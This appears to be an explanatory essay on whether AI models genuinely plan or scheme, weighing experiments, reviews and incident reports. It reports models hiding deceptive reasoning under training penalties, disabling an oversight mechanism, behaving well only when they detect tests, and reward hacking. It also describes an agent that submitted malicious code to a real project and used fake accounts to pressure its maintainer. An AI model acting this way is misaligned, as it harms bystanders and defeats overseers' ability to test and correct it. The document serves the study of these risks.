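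Training can also make the text less informative. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that showed deception. The signs of deception eventually disappeared from the text, but the bad behaviour continued. Even without such a penalty, models have begun to write reasoning full of odd and apparently nonsensical language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) places no limit on this drift, whereas training on supplied examples does. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward the model can expect. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when models learned to solve new kinds of problem, but not when training only drew out existing abilities. This makes it harder to look for plans, because unfamiliar problems can help distinguish a plan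 from a habit, but they are also where the written reasoning is most likely to become hard to read.

A model's written reasoning should therefore be weighed like any other evidence. A model that plans to deceive is fairly likely to write the plan down unless it has been trained not to. But a model without such a plan may also write such a passage by habit, because it has learned from novels and court reports in which people who deceive usually explain why. The passage is stronger evidence of a plan if it mentions details that only a real comparison of options would need, and if changing those details changes what the model does.

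### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". People took this as a new compound word, though she may just have signed for the water and then for the bird. The researchers who raised the apes were attached to them, relied on anecdotes and rarely asked what else could explain an impressive sign.

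The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that apes could learn language, recorded every session between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers and counted what happened. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, repeated requests for an orange in no particular order. The less exciting explanation was that apes had learned to keep signing until somebody gave them what they wanted. This is trial-and-error learning, which Summerfield and colleagues say is very like an AI system exploiting a flaw in its reward.

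They see the same weaknesses in studies that report scheming by language models. In one experiment, a model was told to make public transport more efficient "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. It then learned that its developers wanted something different and that it could still pursue its assigned goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. These models may have formed a goal of their own, but they might equally have been doing what the prompt demanded. If a model with its own goal would disable the oversight 60% of the time, and a model obeying the prompt would do so 50% of the time, then seeing a model disable it raises the probability that it had its own goal from 50% to only about 55%.

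This is a serious objection to the claim that models scheme for their own ends, but a weaker one to the claim that they plan. A model that works out that disabling the oversight would help the buses run on time may be planning even though the prompt gave it that goal, just as a driver gives a satellite navigation device its destination. Summerfield and colleagues similarly distinguish *capability*, what a model can do when instructed, from *propensity*, what it tends to do without instruction. Many of the experiments they criticise are better evidence of capability than of propensity.

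The contrastive belief experiments meet several of their demands. The experiments have control conditions, outcome counts over hundreds of trials, and advance predictions of what a model that doesn't care about the grader should do. The accompanying transcripts are still anecdotes, and Højmark and colleagues label them as cherry-picked.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature more formally in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed whether each of 19 studies measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the full range of the ability in question, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the reviewers rated every study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study failed on any of the three counts, they classed its evidence as "speculative".

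The reviewers had seven assessments of strategic deception, more than for any other property, and judged it "weakly plausible". This means that the evidence points towards strategic deception but has significant weaknesses, and it isn't a probability. One weakness is that the models may have been matching patterns under artificial prompts, without any goal behind the deception. No study in the review did well on the third question, because nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to see what it does.

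The review covers systems released up to the middle of 2025, so its verdict is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues also rate *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", but concede that more generous scoring could reverse this rating. Newer models remark more often that they are being tested, which gives some reason to expect that later evidence will reverse it. Uuk and colleagues add that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and that even this selection supported only a weak verdict.

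### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had agents attempt a cybersecurity challenge, and some attacked targets outside it. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute as attributing 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

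The fake accounts are strategic in the full sense, since they work only through their effect on the maintainer. A plan seems the likelier explanation for them, because the model had to fit the trick to a particular project and person. But the model could have learned the trick as a standard move. An attacker had used it against the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and many people wrote about the plot after it came to light in 2024. The case for a plan is therefore weaker than it would be if nobody had ever described the method.

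The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In some replays it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the institute asked the model about such an attack separately, its answers often described the attack as harmful.

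One explanation is that reinforcement learning on security challenges had given the model a habit of continuing the attack, regardless of information about the victim. A second is that the model was planning, but its goal was to solve the challenge without regard for harm to strangers. A third is that it didn't believe what it read about the victim. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating beliefs in the prompt for this reason. The replays don't show which explanation is right.

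They do show that a model's stated judgement does not reliably predict its conduct. Similarly, the chess network represented a winning sacrifice but played a quieter move. The attacking model was asked about harm in a separate conversation, so it may not have considered the harm at all while attacking. An experimenter could have the model assess the harm immediately before each attack. If the attacks continued at the same rate, forgetting would no longer be a good explanation.

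Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising a test.

### When the difference matters

Whether a model has plans may not matter for designing tests. Kovařík and colleagues argue this and support it with a calculation. They imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Before the tests, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, which here means that it would prefer to write insecure code once people are using it.

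If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A clean record would then reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real use, and writes secure code in tests, always passes, so a clean record leaves the chance at 50%. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each test for real use and writing insecure code, it would pass all of them 37% of the time, and a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment to 27%.

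This calculation doesn't depend on whether the system has plans. The result would be the same for a scheming model, a model with a habit of being careful whenever the input looks like an exam, and the software in Volkswagen's cars that detected emissions tests. To find out whether its tests are informative, a company should check whether the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

Motives become important when a developer has to predict behaviour in conditions that no test has covered, or decide what to do about bad behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two things that people often confuse. *Reward-hacking* means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on the answer. A system can do either without the other:

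| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking | A model works out that faking a test result will score well, and fakes it | A program in a boat-racing game spins round collecting points |
| Not reward-hacking | A model does honest work because it expects a grader to catch any cheating | A model solves the task without considering the grader |

The two models in the bottom row may produce identical work as long as someone is checking it. If the checks stop, or the model on the left comes to believe that they have, it no longer has a reason to be honest. The boat's spinning does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

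Meinke, who supervised the project at Apollo Research, says that almost all models are now reward-seeking, though the Olmo 3 result gives some reason to doubt this. As an example of the danger, Meinke cites an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meinke argues that the models must have been pursuing a high score, because nobody had rewarded them for hacking Hugging Face during training. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the lack of a reward for that particular act. If training had rewarded getting round obstacles in hundreds of other tasks, a general habit of doing so could also have carried over to a new one.

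The remedy also depends on the motive. If a model breaks promises out of a habit tied to certain tasks, its developers can train it on those tasks until the habit disappears. If it breaks them because it thinks the grader prefers finished work, the same training may only teach it that *this* grader checks for honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training would then carry over poorly to situations where nobody is checking. The late o3 checkpoint that believed its grader rewarded honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time, and a developer who saw only that figure might have concluded that the training had worked.

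It is still unknown whether reward-seekers are harder to correct, and *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward Seeking* lists this question first. According to the paper, the case that they are is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model would have a plan in the full sense and would also need a goal that lasts from one task to the next. The contrastive belief experiments were not designed to find such a goal, because each ends when the model finishes its piece of code.
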